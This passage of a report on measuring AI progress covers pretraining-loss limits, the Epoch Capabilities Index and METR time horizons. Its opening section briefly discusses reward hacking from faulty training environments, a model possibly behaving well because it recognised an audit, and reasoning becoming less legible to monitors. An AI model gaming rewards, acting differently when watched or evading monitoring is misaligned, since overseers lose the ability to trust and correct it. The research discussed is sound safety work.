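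Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training can teach the model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task properly. He links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

He also gives misalignment scores for four models that went through post-training in the same period. Lower scores are better:

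| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models behaved better in these automated audits, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. The comparison also doesn't test his main claim, that heavier reinforcement learning makes a small model riskier. To test that, Anthropic would have to train copies of one base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and audit each copy.

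OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan accepts these findings and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. But he replies that better pretraining also produces better monitoring models, and he judges a limit on pretraining alone to be the greater risk.

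The published evidence supports covering both phases of training, since stronger pretraining may hide a model's reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning may distort its goals. It doesn't show which danger is greater.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add measures of what the trained model can do and how its developer uses it:

- a general capability score after post-training, such as the Epoch index
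- internal tests of whether the model can evade monitoring
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans are still involved.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting outside evaluators work within the companies and test unreleased models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already promised evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It also reported how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute.

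Kaplan also supports a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Under it, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research, to leave time for testing. Amodei had announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

These measures would catch many of the cases that loss misses. For example, a limit on the capability score would have caught o3. But a company can measure that score only after post-training, when it already has the model. Developers also need a rule for cases where the measures disagree. If crossing any one limit required a pause, the loss limit would still stop a model like GPT-4.5. If a pause required crossing all of them, a developer could avoid it by manipulating whichever measure is easiest to manipulate.

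### How much would a loss limit slow progress?

Supporters of Pachocki's proposal can accept many of these objections because the proposal already allows for "other measurements". Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric for many possible systems of limits. Another METR employee, speaking personally, doubts that it is exactly the right metric but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because greater efficiency seems to account for much of the recent acceleration.

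Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain possible under such a limit. For the 19 open-weight reasoning models, he fitted an equation that predicts the Epoch index from a base model's loss and the finished model's release date. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to one trillion parameters. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about 52% of the progress (uncertainty range 35–75%) continued without any fall in loss.

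If these rates held under a limit, a 20-point gain would take about 2.9 years instead of 1.5. Ivanov thinks this slowing could be useful, and might even be the right amount, but says a limit could at most halve the pace. He also warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies, especially if a limit left them with no other way to improve.

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the remaining progress could be faster. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in about a year, with almost no change in loss. Anthropic gained 10.5 points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in eight months, with no change. These scores use Anthropic's version of the index, and the period includes the one-time introduction of reasoning training, so they don't give a reliable forecast, but they show that a developer's models can improve quickly for a while at constant loss.

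A limit would also allow research into better pretraining methods to continue. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that developers would keep accumulating these methods while they waited. If someone stole the methods, or the companies abandoned the agreement, the next models could improve very suddenly. He prefers caps on compute, or a delay before companies use new models.

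A loss limit is therefore most defensible as a trigger for review. When a run approaches the agreed value, the developer would pause, let outside evaluators examine the model and show that its monitoring still works. The limit would need to be set in loss per byte on text that an auditor controls, and post-training would need a separate limit. Used alone, a loss limit would let the company with the strongest reinforcement learning continue while stopping others whose finished models were weaker.

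### Loss as a stage marker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People learned that a loss of 0.76 was linked to groundbreaking mathematics only after a model had produced the results. In small-scale experiments, researchers have found losses below which particular test scores begin to rise, but they also found those values by testing models.

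Pachocki's supporters could reply that if nobody knows what a model at 0.69 will be able to do, it is sensible to prepare before training one. This is a good argument for a limit, but the 0.68–0.70 window still isn't a capability stage, because a stage needs an entry condition that describes an ability.

Loss is much more useful to researchers. With the same text and tokenizer, they can use it to detect small improvements in pretraining that a benchmark would miss, and developers can use it to help forecast how strong a model will be. Raschka notes that loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds that it still tracks perceived real-world performance surprisingly well. But GPT-4o and o3 would be at the same stage on any loss-based scale, despite the 22 points between them.

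## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 come from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI publishes the index, using the method that Ho and colleagues developed with Google DeepMind. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation uses only test results and ignores training compute, training time, release date and developer.

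### How the scale works

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model with capability 150 should score about 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140, because 0.1 × (150 − 140) = 1 and 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. It should score about 27% on a benchmark of difficulty 160.

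The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore sharply separates models near its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

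Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks. In this imaginary example, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | Not tested |
| Linking model | 73% | 27% |
| Newer model | Not tested | 73% |

The linking model is 10 points above the difficulty of X and 10 below that of Y, so Y is 20 points harder than X. The older model is level with X and the newer one is 10 points above Y, so the newer model is 30 points ahead of the older one. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 95% for the newer model on X and about 12% for the older one on Y.

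In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance and the results are noisy, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the values at once by finding those that best fitted 1,324 results. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they do little to link the benchmarks.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues estimated these models' capabilities at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on their scale equals about 24 index points.

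### The Bayesian revision

Epoch AI changed the calculation on 4 November 2026, as Álvarez and Barry (2026) report in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new version estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes the average for each model with a 90% interval. Each sample from the fit includes a score for every model, so researchers can estimate the probability that one model is ahead of another from the share of samples in which it scores higher.

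The statistical distribution behind the new version does not allow scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. This is plausible because a score x affects the estimate through ln(x/(1 − x)), which is 4.6 for 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%. The effect of a perfect score therefore depends on an arbitrary cut-off, and the strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

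### Current scores and the trend

These scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, before the revision:

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
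| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places when Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* later that month.

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the other record-setters. The best score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among the others. The reasoning line starts in September 2024, nearly 5 points above the other line. It reaches 168 when extended to mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge of that interval, about five months ahead of the line, although the comparison is rough because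 the method changed.

### Tests for acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested for a speed-up by fitting two joined lines and estimating from the data where they met. The rate of improvement increased by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold. Epoch AI later found a similar change at the same date in the public index, whose rate of increase went from about 8 points a year to about 15.

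When Ho and colleagues ran this test on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The acceleration it dates in the real data also began five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which slightly weakens the usual explanation that reasoning models caused it.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried a stricter test with eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated. It did this for the index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML. On the first three, a separate line for reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

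Several other upward-bending curves did almost as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other areas may have been slower.

### Anthropic's version

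Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, reports that this version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. For example, o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version and 147 on Epoch AI's. Private benchmarks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them.

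Anthropic uses its version of the index to look for changes in the pace of progress. It fits one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company used this ratio to check whether progress had departed from its earlier trend.

Measurement error can distort the ratio when only a few models come after the break. Suppose a company's models had been gaining 15 points a year, and a new one, released four months after the last, scores 10 points higher instead of the expected 5. The new slope is 30 points a year, so the ratio is 2. If measurement error had added 3 of those 10 points, the true ratio would be 1.4.

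A steeper slope also has more than one possible cause. The blogger nostalgebraist's argument that trend breaks came at different dates in different companies can be checked roughly against Epoch AI's September data:

| Company | Models compared | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o1 | May to December 2024 | 23 |
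| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2024 to April 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2024 to February 2025 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February to September 2025 | 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

OpenAI's fastest period was in 2024, and Anthropic's began in late 2025. This supports the argument that the companies' timing differed, though Anthropic's quick gains up to February 2025 fit less well with the claim that its trend changed only later that year. These rates depend heavily on which models one picks, and the early scores are uncertain by several points. The ratio alone isn't enough to distinguish a late gain due to reinforcement learning from the effect of AI-assisted research, which requires evidence about how the company did the research.

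### What ten points mean

Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. With a slope of 0.1, a ten-point rise always multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. But this regularity follows from the formula, and test results can't establish that equal changes in odds are equal gains in ability.

A scale with capability K = e^(C/10) and difficulty L = e^(D/10), where C and D are the original capability and difficulty, would fit the same results equally well. At a slope of 0.1, the expected score becomes K/(K + L), and every prediction stays the same. But the step from 140 to 150 on the original scale is about 55 times as large as the step from 100 to 110 when measured in K, and a steady gain of 14 points a year becomes exponential growth.

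An abrupt break in the trend would show up on both scales, because converting between them multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. A gradual acceleration might show up on only one.

The spacing matters much less for a stage boundary, because the same models pass a threshold of 150 on the first scale and e^15 on the second. It becomes a problem if someone sets stages at 150, 160 and 170 and assumes the steps between them are equally important. Epoch AI cautions that other quantities may not increase linearly with index points. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 10 points would raise a system's time horizon from one hour to four, or from ten hours to forty.

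### One number for many abilities

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and argues that a single number is reasonable because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, the median was still 0.68.

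The exceptions are systematic. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Another analysis they cite found a second pattern in the scores, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which its author named "Claudiness".

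Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, scored 96 in Epoch AI's data, about the same as the general-purpose Llama 2-7B, which has roughly a fifth as many parameters. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model that scores 160 overall.

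### Saturated, leaked and selected tests

Combining benchmarks lets the index continue after any one of them saturates, but only if someone keeps adding harder ones. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how much precision is lost as a benchmark saturates, using FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In its simplified model, a score of 50% implies an index value of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The S-curve relating scores to index values is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same error in the score produces an error about five times larger in the index.

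Few models do well on new benchmarks, so there is little evidence of how hard these benchmarks are, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty.

Leaked questions can raise scores too. Suppose a model would score 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, but its training data included the answers to a fifth of the questions. It would get those right and half of the rest, scoring 60%. On this benchmark alone, it would look 4 points more capable, which is more than three months of progress at the recent rate. Clean results on other benchmarks would reduce the error, but leaks across many benchmarks would add up.

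Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can also optimise for particular benchmarks, and cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index understates the lead of closed models. Developers may also report only flattering results. Epoch AI reduces this selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whatever the outcome. Leaked benchmark questions can still inflate those scores.

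People also choose what goes into the index. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues admit that their selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

### From a score to a named stage

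A stage based on the index would first need a frozen version of the index, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever it adds results. A model's score can therefore change even if the model doesn't. In an earlier release of the data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, their scores were 153.1 and 153.3. If the stage had started at 153.5, Gemini 3 Pro would have entered it and then dropped out.

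The stage would also need a rule for uncertainty. With an entry score of 160, four models in the September data had central estimates above the threshold (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). Seven had at least part of their 90% interval above it, but none had the whole interval above it. A regulator worried about missing a dangerous model might count all seven, but a company that wants to announce an achievement should have to show that its model's whole interval is above 160. Either way, testers would have to specify the tools and inference compute each model may use, and set minimum scores in any field where weakness or strength matters on its own.

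Most importantly, someone would have to show what models can do at the chosen score. If the stage is meant for systems that can do an employee's work, evaluators should give real work to models on both sides of the boundary and check that those above it succeed. Hong tried six models on work tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, so even the highest scores on the index in November 2026 would not have justified saying that a model could do an employee's work.

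## METR's time horizon: ability measured in hours of human work

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, usually at a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. An employer can more easily tell from this what work a model could take over than from an Epoch index score of 160. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and has revised it twice since.

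### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method starts with tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are research engineering tasks of about eight hours each. One 56-minute task involves working out from examples how to convert data files and then writing a program to do it. Every task has automatic scoring.

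METR then timed skilled people on the tasks. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average but didn't know the particular project. The team collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of each task. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time.

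Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, with tools for running commands and editing files. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, success meant reaching a human-level score.

Finally, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person t hours, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

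Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. The Epoch index uses the same kind of curve but estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. The same curve gives these results for other lengths:

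| Human working time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which p equals 0.8. At that length, the slope times the number of doublings equals ln 4, or about 1.39, so the number of doublings is 2.3. Halving 4 hours 2.3 times gives about 48 minutes, one fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

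The 4 hours are the time a person would need for the task, not the model's running time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A model that solves 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems has done 1,000 one-hour tasks, not one 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could have solved one problem each.

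A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and the latest horizons

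The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through the leading models from this period and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

That figure is now out of date. For METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the group enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The estimates since then imply much faster growth:

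| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Revised tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Revised tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Part of the difference comes from the change in tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the original set and 89 days on the revised one. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

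Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

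Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

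Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the headline 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon rose by only about 40%. Anyone who needs dependable results would have noticed an improvement much smaller than the rise in the 50% horizon.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that its time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, Tokenfeed reported. In November, METR added tasks estimated to take people much longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete work on the expanded set that takes a person about a working week.

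### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. The revised set had few tasks that the strongest models failed, and no tasks longer than 30 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview extended to 55 hours, well beyond the longest task. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

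With so few long tasks, small choices can have large effects. In an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. The horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a handful of research engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

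A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its record improves, because of the shape of the curve. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve dropped more steeply without the occasional failures on easy tasks. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them takes a lot of specialist work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, even if nobody failed. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. When it compared such estimates with measured times, 80% were within a factor of four, so a task listed at 16 hours might take only four. The tasks with the longest listed times are especially likely to be overestimated, because overestimating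 a task's length makes it more likely to end up in that group. METR's rough correction for these errors would lower the leading 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

METR acknowledges the problem in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that measuring these capabilities has become more difficult.

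METR's main reply to doubts about precision is that the trend matters more than any one model's horizon. In a note on limitations for METR (2026), one of the original paper's lead authors wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A set of tasks that happens to be unusually easy for AI raises every model's horizon, so the rate of growth changes less than the horizons do.

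An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports him on human times. It allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. Every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's typical participant was faster or slower than the intended one by as much as individuals usually differ. The choice of tasks is a bigger threat to the trend, since METR's revision shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth.

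### The people behind the hours

How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested this with software problems from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. This standard is reasonable as long as everyone applies it. A manager who reads "eight hours" as a day's work by an experienced team member will greatly overestimate the model, because the contractor comparison suggests that person might finish the task in only about half an hour to an hour and a half.

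The motivation of the human participants can also affect a horizon estimate. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon differently, as the task length at which a model's success rate drops to that of METR's human participants. The resulting horizon of over 800,000 years mostly means that Claude had caught up with those participants. METR has acknowledged that the participants' incentives were not especially strong. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.5 under this definition shrinks to 35.9 minutes. METR's standard measure is far less sensitive to participants' motivation because it compares a model with a fixed success rate. But the example shows that it would be risky to announce "human-level" performance based on these human results.

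Counting failed human attempts would push the estimate in the other direction. METR leaves them out when it calculates a task's length, so a task that one person finishes in three hours and another abandons after eight counts as a three-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%. METR says it leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

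### Does human time predict difficulty for AI?

On METR's tasks, human time predicts AI success fairly well, explaining about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates in the original study. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considers the clear trend a sign that the time horizon measures something real. He also points out exceptions. Some puzzles about space or everyday physics take people moments but defeat AI systems, while some work that would take people an extremely long time is quick for AI.

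Task difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time humans need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Thirty-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

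Human time is a much weaker guide when the kind of work changes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating computers through their screens. Horizons grew exponentially in these areas too, but from very different levels. Mathematics was close to software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble interpreting what was on the screen. A model with a four-hour horizon on software could therefore have a horizon of only about two and a half to six minutes on visual computer use. In its limitations note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

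METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and don't require negotiating with colleagues. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that can be checked this way. When Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing conditions or limited resources, models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. This is evidence that progress was not confined to the tidiest tasks, although even the messier ones were scored automatically.

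METR's later work suggests that the scoring method makes a large difference. Models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. The November update added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

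Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. He compared estimated METR horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. However, Naam derived his METR horizons from scores on the Epoch index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion rather than from the difference between tidy tasks and real ones.

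### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests more directly whether AI agents can produce usable work. It gives agents real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, including many kinds of work outside software. Evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. An agent gets no credit for a nearly finished product.

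The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. By then, GPT-5 already had a time horizon of more than three hours on METR's revised tasks, so a horizon of several hours did not mean that AI could replace a freelancer for an afternoon. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra is the most useful comparison because it has results on both measures. It completes about half of METR's week-long tasks but matches the professional on only about one freelance project in five. These results are compatible, since the freelance projects require different skills and are judged by a stricter standard. But it would be misleading to conclude from the time horizon that the model can do a week of a freelancer's work.

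The freelance score's rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year also counts against the opposite conclusion, that progress on tidy benchmarks has little effect on paid work. Agents have improved quickly on both. Customers can interpret the freelance score more easily than the time horizon, but the time horizon's main strength is that it shows how performance changes with the length of a task, which the freelance score doesn't. Both measures depend on which projects or tasks they include.

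### "Day-long tasks" as a stage

A stage label such as "day-long tasks" is useful because it describes an ability and its entry condition stays the same when better models appear. But it is hard to tell whether a particular model has reached the stage.

If a model enters the stage when its horizon reaches eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 qualifies on its central estimate of 12 hours. It doesn't qualify if METR leaves out the public tasks, which reduces the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. It also doesn't qualify if its whole interval must be above eight hours, because the interval starts at 5.3 hours. The early version of Mythos Preview narrowly meets the interval requirement, with a lower end of 8.5 hours.

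The required success rate matters even more. At 80%, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 70 minutes, which would put it in a stage for hour-long tasks. METR says in its limitations note that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially when mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. On the curve in the worked example, the 98% horizon would be under three minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for such high success rates because measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length and almost no scoring errors.

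The right success rate depends on what the stage is used for. A company deciding which work to give an AI without review needs a high rate. A regulator worried about cyberattacks may need a rate below 50%, since an attacker can often try again and needs to succeed only once.

A defensible version of the label would therefore be "completes half of self-contained software tasks that take a newly hired engineer a day", because people can easily take the short version to mean that the model can do a day of anyone's job. The label would also need a fixed set of tasks, and a separate result for any other field it was meant to cover.

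Kwa and colleagues used their original trend to forecast when models would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, and their central estimate was mid-2029. That is only about two doublings beyond a horizon of one working week, which would take seven or eight months at the latest rate. But people who work on something for a month usually consult colleagues and get feedback from a manager, and none of the original tasks included this. Before anyone could test for a "month-long tasks" stage, METR or someone else would have to decide how much of that help to give the model.

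## Named levels of general ability, from DeepMind to the OECD

A four-hour time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of how well a model interprets images or works out what another person wants. Several schemes meant to cover general ability divide it into levels or domains and describe each in words. The descriptions are easy to understand, but someone still has to decide which level a system has reached, which is hardest when the system is excellent at some things and poor at others.

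### Levels measured against people

The best-known scheme comes from Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and drew six principles from them. The first is to judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it gained the ability, so training compute does not affect the rating. The rating also does not depend on whether the system is conscious or whether anyone has put it to use.

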